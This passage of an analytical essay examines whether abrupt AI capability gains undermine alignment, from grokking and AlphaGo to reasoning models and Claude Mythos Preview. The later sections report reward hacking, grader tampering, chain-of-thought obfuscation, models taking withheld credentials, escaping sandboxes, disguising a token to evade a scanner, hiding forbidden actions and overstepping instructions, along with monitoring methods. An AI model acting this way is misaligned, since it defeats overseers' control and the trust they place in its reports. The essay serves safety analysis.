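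In each case the jump coincided with a change in attention. On the sequence task, for example, two important heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on particular earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This was enough to make the ability appear one checkpoint early. The rest of the earlier network could already use the right information, but its heads were not yet attending to it.

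One checkpoint is typically only 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000, and the researchers chose the 16 heads because they helped most. The experiment therefore doesn't show that abilities are ready long before they appear. An artificial task gives stronger evidence that attention is the bottleneck. A small transformer had to work out 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. Normally its loss alternated between plateaus and drops. When Baherwani and colleagues built in a bias towards the correct bits from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned the task almost at once.

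### Does this happen in large models?

Classical grokking needs many passes over a small set of examples. By the end of cleanup, Nanda and colleagues' network had gone through its 3,800 sums 14,000 times. A large language model sees most of its training text about once, so it is unclear whether grokking could happen there.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a piece of training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. Benchmark scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a lot of text in the same area. Different groups of data went through this change at different times, and harder material took longer, so there was no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

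This is stronger evidence of a delay than of a jump. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became reliably correct, and any group chosen that way will appear to jump at that checkpoint. "Memorised" is also a loose term here, because in single-pass training the loss on a text can settle before the model trains on it, which would normally count as generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the pattern may not come from pretraining alone.

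Muckatira and colleagues avoided fine-tuning by testing grammar. They trained models with 35 million, 60 million and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. Every 100 steps, they checked whether the models gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They separated the pairs by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. On five points of grammar, including subject–verb agreement, accuracy reached 80% earlier on the familiar phrases than on the unfamiliar ones.

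Random divisions of the same sentences rarely produced such long delays, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But phrases that appear in web text are probably more common and may simply be easier. Muckatira and colleagues also chose points of grammar on which they could measure a transition, then dropped the only one of the six candidates that showed no delay.

Neither study does much to answer Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), who argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking is an edge case and not a practical concern in training frontier models. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, weakens as the data grows, and looks more dramatic when researchers plot accuracy instead of loss. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, but Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that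 this required starting parameters much larger than usual. Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect less grokking in language models. Their explanation requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, whereas a language model has many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

Abrupt gains from parts that multiply each other's effect are more likely to matter at scale, because they need neither repeated data nor a memorising stage. The ability only has to depend, as induction heads do, on several parts that are of little use separately. However, researchers have isolated such parts only in very small networks, and most of the abilities they have studied are narrow, such as adding two numbers or continuing a sequence.

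Induction heads are an exception, since they improve predictions across much ordinary text. They are the best evidence here that a broad gain can arrive abruptly in a large model. But they formed perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, and Olsson and colleagues found no later bump in the loss.

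## How large were the jumps from AlphaGo to reasoning models, and how did safety measures fare?

The research group AI Impacts searched nearly forty technological trends, from the span of bridges to the power of explosives, for cases where a finished technology leapt ahead of the ones before it. Experiments on small networks don't show how often this happens. The group measured each leap, or discontinuity, in years ahead of the earlier trend. An AI model's lead in months is calculated the same way.

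*Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2020) identified ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its previous rate of progress, and another five that put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. The first nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of more than a century, but AI Impacts had looked for discontinuous cases, so the share across all technologies is probably lower. Even in this sample, a trend averaged only one such jump per thousand years.

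None of the ten came from AI. AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and found it less than ten years ahead of trend, though it had only two earlier years of competition results to extrapolate from. It also found that Go programs took about thirty years to get from beginner level to beating the best human players. Progress was much faster toward the end of that period.

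### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which describes the program, says people had thought this was at least a decade away. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

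Elo ratings give a sense of the size of the jump. A lead of d points corresponds to winning odds of

10^(d / 400) to 1

Silver and colleagues rated Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier programs, at 1,929 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan at 3,140. The 1,211-point gap means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in AlphaGo's favor. That version ran on many computers, but a single-machine version still reached 2,890, so extra hardware during play accounts for only a small part of the gap.

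AlphaGo had begun by learning from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported that after three days of training, Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The gain over DeepMind's best existing program was smaller. AlphaGo Master already had a rating of 4,858, and a Zero trained for 40 days reached 5,185. That difference predicts an 87% win rate for Zero, which won 89 of the 100 games they played. Zero was remarkable mainly for learning so quickly and with so little human knowledge.

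Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, took this as evidence for abrupt gains. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that a fairly simple program had overtaken centuries of human knowledge within days, without any recursive self-improvement. The economist Robin Hanson, who had been debating the subject with him since 2008, replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that Go is one narrow task. Simple general methods have often won at one task, but Hanson expected human-level AI to need a great many different tools, which would arrive separately.

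Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a different reason to expect smooth progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). When many people are competing to build something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first. Go was a poor example of this because small teams had written most of the earlier programs and there was little money in it, so one well-funded company could get far ahead of the trend.

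Hanson's reply looks weaker now that one way of training language models makes them competent at a very wide range of tasks. Christiano's reply has held up better, because capability jumps in the heavily funded field of language models have been much smaller than AlphaGo's.

Neither Go program offers much evidence about whether alignment survives a jump in ability, since there was hardly any alignment to break. The rules of Go define winning exactly, and the programs could act only by choosing moves. Later work on Go does show that a large gain in ability need not bring reliability. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, an open program similar in design to AlphaGo Zero. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into mistakes that a human amateur could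 exploit. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), published eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee, tests several defences. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

### GPT-3

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, described OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020. The model could often do a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, without further training. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced fifteen months earlier. Its loss stayed close to the existing scaling law, so GPT-3 was much less of a jump when plotted against compute than when plotted by date.

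GPT-3 was also hard to direct. Someone who typed an instruction might get a list of similar instructions, because that is a plausible way for a text to continue. OpenAI initially controlled misuse by limiting access and reviewing customers' applications.

The main remedy, InstructGPT, came in January 2022, about 20 months after GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model produced. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training the model further with reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

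Researchers had been training AI systems on human preferences since at least 2017, but after GPT-3 it still took OpenAI 20 months to make this work as the standard way of directing a large language model. GPT-3's capabilities arrived well before the method for controlling them, so the model had no alignment training that a capability jump could undo.

### How big was the step to reasoning models?

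By the time reasoning models arrived in September 2024, there was enough data to measure a jump properly. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its four capability measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line, meaning constant progress, to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. One option used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

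A flexible curve will fit past data well even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and compared its forecasts with the scores of models released over the next six months. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the test. Separate lines did best on every measure except the WeirdML V2 index, so Epoch AI concluded that there was a one-off jump followed by a faster rate of improvement. The finding also held when Epoch AI included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

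The winning curve supports only limited conclusions. On each individual measure, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The separate lines also depend on hindsight. The test on the ECI starts in June 2024, before any reasoning models had come out, so nobody could have drawn a line through them at the time. The analysis also can't show how much each of several changes contributed, because they happened within a few months: labs used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more compute on each answer.

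Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models released at nearly the same time gives a rough estimate of the jump. In Epoch AI's table, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, while Google's non-reasoning Gemini 1.5 Pro, released 12 days later, scored 132.7. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that is an eight-month lead, though the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap. In December, the full o1 scored 142.7, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, released six days earlier, scored 135.2. That is a 15-month lead at the same rate, and the intervals do not overlap.

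AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years' progress as discontinuities, so this step was unremarkable by its standard. But that standard is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. Ten years of progress at the old rate would be 60 points, about the gap between Meta's small LLaMA-7B of February 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026. A developer could be badly unprepared even for a model that arrives 15 months ahead of schedule.

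### Why a faster rate followed

Epoch AI estimates that until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then made it worthwhile to scale up post-training. With these techniques, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Epoch AI calculates that reasoning training improved o1's performance on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about as much as a ninefold increase in compute over GPT-4o would have.

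This let developers keep improving their models with little additional compute. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. OpenAI reported that performance improved with more reinforcement learning compute, as it had with pretraining compute, and that it had increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold for o3. But another tenfold increase, from 10% to 100% of the pretraining compute, would raise the total by about 80%. After the early increases, further gains therefore depend on bigger budgets or better methods.

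The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 separates these gains from those of pretraining. The scores of 127 and 149 come from the December 2026 post by Kaplan, which set OpenAI's published losses beside Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
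| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 despite having a clearly better base model. This was unusual compared with an earlier generation. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while the ECI score rose by only about 7 points in Epoch AI's data.

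It is less certain that o3 was built on GPT-4o. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI started from GPT-4.1, a later non-reasoning model. On the ECI, o3 is 18 points above GPT-4o but only 9.5 above GPT-4.1, so starting from GPT-4.1 would roughly halve the gain attributable to reasoning training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that OpenAI's change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the loss figures, and that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text. He still concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

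Open models allow a partial check, because outsiders can measure their loss directly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For a given pretraining loss, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of improvement among the best open models. Better pretraining therefore still mattered a good deal for open models in the reasoning era. Ivanov thinks the proportion may differ at the closed labs.

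### Refusals improved

By the time o1-preview came out, labs routinely trained models to refuse harmful requests, filtered inputs and outputs, and tested for dangerous abilities before release. Refusals became considerably more robust with o1-preview. On one of OpenAI's hardest tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4o scored 22 out of 100 and o1-preview scored 84.

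*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the new reasoning ability for safety. OpenAI trained o-series models on examples of reasoning that referred to its written safety rules, so the models learned to recall the relevant rule and work out how it applied before answering. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that complied. There was no delay comparable to the 20 months after GPT-3, because the safety method relied on the same reasoning that made the models more capable. However, jailbreak tests measure how a model responds to forbidden requests, and they provide little evidence of how it behaves during a long programming task.

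### Reward hacking

In programming, the new training led to reward hacking, a problem the old safeguards did not solve. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score from the program grading its work without doing what the user wanted, for example by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers had known about this for years in simpler systems, but reasoning models brought it into widely used products.

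OpenAI's safety report on o1-preview describes an early example of a model reaching its goal by a route the designers had not intended. During a harmless hacking exercise, a fault prevented the target computer from starting. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the secret text the model was supposed to steal.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and users soon found it writing code designed only to pass the tests. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that such hard-coding had fallen by 67% and 69% respectively on its evaluations, after it changed its training environments and rewards and improved its monitoring. This partial fix came with the new models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained in use.

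Models from more than one company had this problem. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because models could see the whole scoring program. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing.

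METR asked o3 ten times whether cheating of this kind matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time, so a misunderstanding of the instructions does not explain the behaviour very well. Training on human preferences had taught models to give an acceptable answer to that question but had not stopped them from cheating when a grader rewarded it.

Epoch AI found that progress had sped up in mathematics and programming, where answers can be graded automatically. A model might learn to exploit any automatic check, so the labs improved fastest in the areas where reward hacking was most likely.

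### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models also gave developers a new thing to inspect, the chain of thought a model writes while working on a problem, which can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. OpenAI hid the raw text from o1-preview's users, partly so that it could monitor the model's reasoning without training that reasoning to be polite or comply with policy.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model during programming tasks. The model's reasoning sometimes included explicit plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of systematic reward hacks, while one that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60%. A weaker model could therefore help supervise a stronger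 one, which is encouraging for anyone worried about sudden capability gains.

Baker and colleagues then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating. This worked at first, but with more training the model learned to keep its intentions out of the chain of thought while continuing to cheat, which made the monitor much less useful. They recommended against penalising the chain of thought in this way, even though developers would then have to tolerate some misbehaviour that they could have reduced through training.

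Reading a model's reasoning is unreliable even without such a penalty. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 39%. They then trained models in artificial environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Those tasks were simple enough to answer without any written reasoning. Monitoring should work better when a model has to plan a difficult action in writing, as in many of Baker and colleagues' programming tasks.

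## What happened to alignment when Claude Mythos Preview came out above the trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. It restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. The model's capabilities improved on those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, by more than earlier Anthropic releases had improved on theirs. Anthropic also tested the model's alignment at length and published the results, so the release is a useful real-world test of the claim that abrupt capability gains break alignment.

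### How far above the trend

The *System Card* (2026), the safety report Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview, introduced the company's AECI index. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic used only those of its models that had set a new high. It chose one of them as a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Three breakpoints gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio is mostly the result of dividing one jump by a very short time. A one-time jump and a lasting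 increase in the rate would both produce a high ratio here, so the ratio doesn't show which of them happened.

The distance from the old line is easier to interpret. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above. For Mythos Preview, that gives

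12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months ahead of trend

Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead, which is within normal variation. The figure for Mythos Preview is rough, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview ran from 2.7 points below its score to 3.9 above. An interval of that width would put the lead between three and nine months. OpenAI's o1 was about 15 months ahead in December 2024, but the trend was much slower then, so each month of lead represented fewer points.

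In cybersecurity, the lead was probably larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The advance was clear in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

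The jump in capability was less clear in finding the flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have been searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

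### Explanations for the jump

The simplest explanation for why Mythos Preview came out above the trend is its size. Mythos is a new tier of model, and leaked material described it as larger than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview was above trend because it could make use of its extra size, and that the position of Opus 4.7 supports this. If Anthropic had found a method that improved every model, a new Opus should have risen above the line as well, but neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 did.

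Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence on whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who had made their advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic has not published the details because it considers the research sensitive, but it gave outside reviewers more information. If AI-driven research had caused the jump, the improved model could have sped up further research. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. METR later suspected that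 the staff estimates were too high.

These two explanations are compatible, since a research advance may have made a larger model worth training. Some of the jump may also come from the index itself, because Anthropic chose the benchmarks and a company's models may do unusually well on tests it watches closely. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. Epoch AI's result is partly independent support, because the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups ran many of the tests behind it, but it covers only cybersecurity.

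Later models suggest that the jump raised scores once without lastingly changing how fast they grew. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview, gives scores of 161.3 for the new model and 158.9 for the old one, a difference of 2.4 points. The old trend of 13.6 points a year would have added 2.3 points in that time, while a rate of 28.8 points a year would have added 5.0. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, but Mythos 5.1 continued the pattern in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time event that moved the trend line upward. By then the new tier's advantage was disappearing, and Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.

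### Better aligned and more dangerous

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model yet on nearly every measure the company had. Compared with Opus 4.6, testers succeeded in misusing it less than half as often, and deceptive behaviour fell by more than half. Even so, Anthropic thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier release. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk of the model's own actions contributing to severe harm as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

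Both judgements can be correct because risk depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much unsupervised work people give it, and how much damage each bad action does. If the rate of harmful actions per task halves, but people hand over three times as many unsupervised tasks and each harmful action does twice as much damage, expected harm triples (0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3). Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous routes. Greater skill also made the model harder to supervise, since it often completed tasks in ways its users would not have thought of.

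The jump also weakened the evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic's safety argument for a new model is partly that people have used earlier models heavily without seeing signs of dangerous hidden goals, and that similar training should produce a similar model. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the gap in capability was larger than usual. It had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily make a model consistently or subtly misaligned. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model, so Anthropic was less confident that the result applied to Mythos Preview. Soares's argument depends on a far more extreme version of this problem, in which evidence from weaker systems stops applying to a stronger one.

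### What the first review missed

Anthropic saw during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a new model widely as an agent. About a dozen sets of checks found no sign of consistent misaligned goals. In one of them, the model refused to help steal its own parameters even under pressure. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February.

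Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them involving early versions. Some versions obtained passwords and other resources that Anthropic had withheld. When asked to stop a single evaluation, one version stopped every other user's similar evaluations, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Another time, a tester told the model to try to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, then posted details of the escape on obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, an early version did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide it.

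Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a goal of its own. Even these early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. The jump in capability therefore doesn't seem to have made the model more inclined to misbehave, but it did make the model much more capable of acting on a familiar tendency to get around obstacles.

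The review missed the worst of this behaviour partly because it was rare and appeared mainly in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic's automated tests simulated poorly. Only a small group could use the model during the review, so they tried it in fewer settings than staff did later. The short deadline also encouraged them to look for the most blatant failures. Monitoring of real use eventually caught the incidents, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them.

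Before the April release, Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times to address these behaviours and added tests for them. All the severe incidents came from versions that predated the most effective changes, and Anthropic found no clear case of concealment in the final model. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. In one test, outside evaluators gave it a record of itself apparently sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

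### How well this tests the claim

The episode is evidence against a simple version of the sharp left turn, in which any large gain in capability strips away trained behaviour. Mythos Preview was five months ahead of trend, and most of the dispositions Anthropic measured improved. But five months is a small jump compared with the one Soares describes, and he would not expect alignment to fail in a system this far below the capability level he considers dangerous. Anthropic also improved its alignment training while the model was becoming more capable, so nobody knows how the same jump would have affected alignment without those improvements.

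Nearly all the evidence on alignment comes from Anthropic and concerns behaviour it could observe. Anthropic could have observed the same behaviour from a model that hid its aims well enough. It considers this unlikely, partly because it believes its earlier models could not have hidden such aims reliably, and those models showed no warning signs. But this reasoning relies on earlier models as a guide to the new one, and the jump in capabilities made them a weaker guide.

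The case more firmly supports the narrower claim that Anthropic's new review, designed for an unusually capable model, missed that model's most worrying behaviour. The company learned about the behaviour only after it began using the model. One developer's experience cannot show how often this would happen elsewhere, or whether the next failure would be as easy to recover from.

### After the jump

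Alignment did not improve steadily with later releases. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 had a similar safety profile to Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was still its best-aligned model. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview but slightly less aligned, about level with Opus 4.8.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three such incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. The fourth dated from January and had gone unnoticed for more than six months. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so the Mythos Preview jump could not have caused it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month lists as a limitation of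 its analysis that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Reckless behaviour did become less common. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time. With Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, Anthropic saw fewer such actions in its own day-to-day use. It credited both better alignment and stronger controls on potentially destructive tools.

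When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Mythos 5.1 outperformed Mythos 5 on most capability evaluations, so lower capability doesn't explain the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from later in September, describes a model that matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, and still rates the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further gains in coding and reasoning.

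Mythos 5 acted recklessly even though it was in line with the shifted trend, so a model does not have to come out above trend to do so. Mythos 5.1 was more capable but acted recklessly less often, which suggests that training and outside controls can offset some of the added risk. But monitoring may have missed some of what Mythos 5.1 did. It was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

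## Where could a sudden gain occur: in training, between model generations or after release?

The worst incidents with Claude Mythos Preview happened before its release, while Anthropic's staff were using early versions. A sudden gain could also come earlier, during a training run, or much later, when people find better ways to use a model that no longer changes. The timing affects who notices the gain, which safeguards are running and how much the developer can still undo.

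### Within a training run

An ability can appear abruptly in training once the parts it depends on are in place. During pretraining, this would do no immediate harm, because the network only predicts text. During reinforcement learning, the model runs code and uses tools in its training environments, so it could use a new ability before anyone had tested for it.

Developers watch for such changes by testing snapshots of a model saved during training. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Mythos Preview and judged its capabilities from the release candidates and from trends during training. It ran its automated tests of biological and chemical knowledge on multiple snapshots and reported the highest score on each test.

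Slower tests take too long to repeat as the model changes during training. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of the model for its expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from it, and for its trials with human participants. It relied on the automated scores to judge that this snapshot was about as capable as the finished model. If a dangerous ability had emerged after the snapshot, and the automated tests did not cover it, the most thorough checks would have missed it.

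Two checkpoints of one model can differ in important ways. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and that the later one was the first model to break all the way through both of the institute's simulated computer networks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a survey of testing periods, cautions that the checkpoint outside evaluators receive could differ meaningfully from the model the public gets.

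There is little published evidence on how large such differences usually are. In November 2026 METR published a chart of Anthropic's capability index that included some unnamed internal models. On LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) guesses from the dates that two of these were other checkpoints of models Anthropic had released. If so, each differed from the released version by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year.

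During training, only the developer can detect a gain, and only by looking for it. The developer's main protections are isolating the training environments and monitoring what the model does in them. Anthropic automatically screened a large share of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning transcripts. In a few episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work without writing that reasoning down. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of the grader increased during training.

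The protections can also fail. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with that model, but said the same standard would be insufficient for more capable models. But if the isolation holds, a gain during training is the easiest kind to reverse, because the developer can stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint, losing only time and computing power.

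### Between generations

A new model can combine a larger network with all the research its developer has done since the last one. gw notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud is a base model from around the time of the 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Some improvements can only go into a fresh training run, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. These improvements therefore accumulate and reach users together, even if the model's abilities grew smoothly during training.

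The developer's own staff are the first to use a new model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. For Mythos Preview, this period lasted six weeks.

Internal use before full testing is risky because the least-tested version of a model may have access to the most sensitive systems, including a company's source code and research computers. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

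METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

But internal use also uncovers problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

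In one case, OpenAI asked the model to find a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest, and to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access, and then submitted its results publicly. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner would not recognise it.

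OpenAI paused internal access and used these incidents to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, it found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

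Pausing the model did not undo everything it had done. OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7. This was harmless because the model had only revealed a training trick, but if it had published a stolen password or a working cyberattack, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

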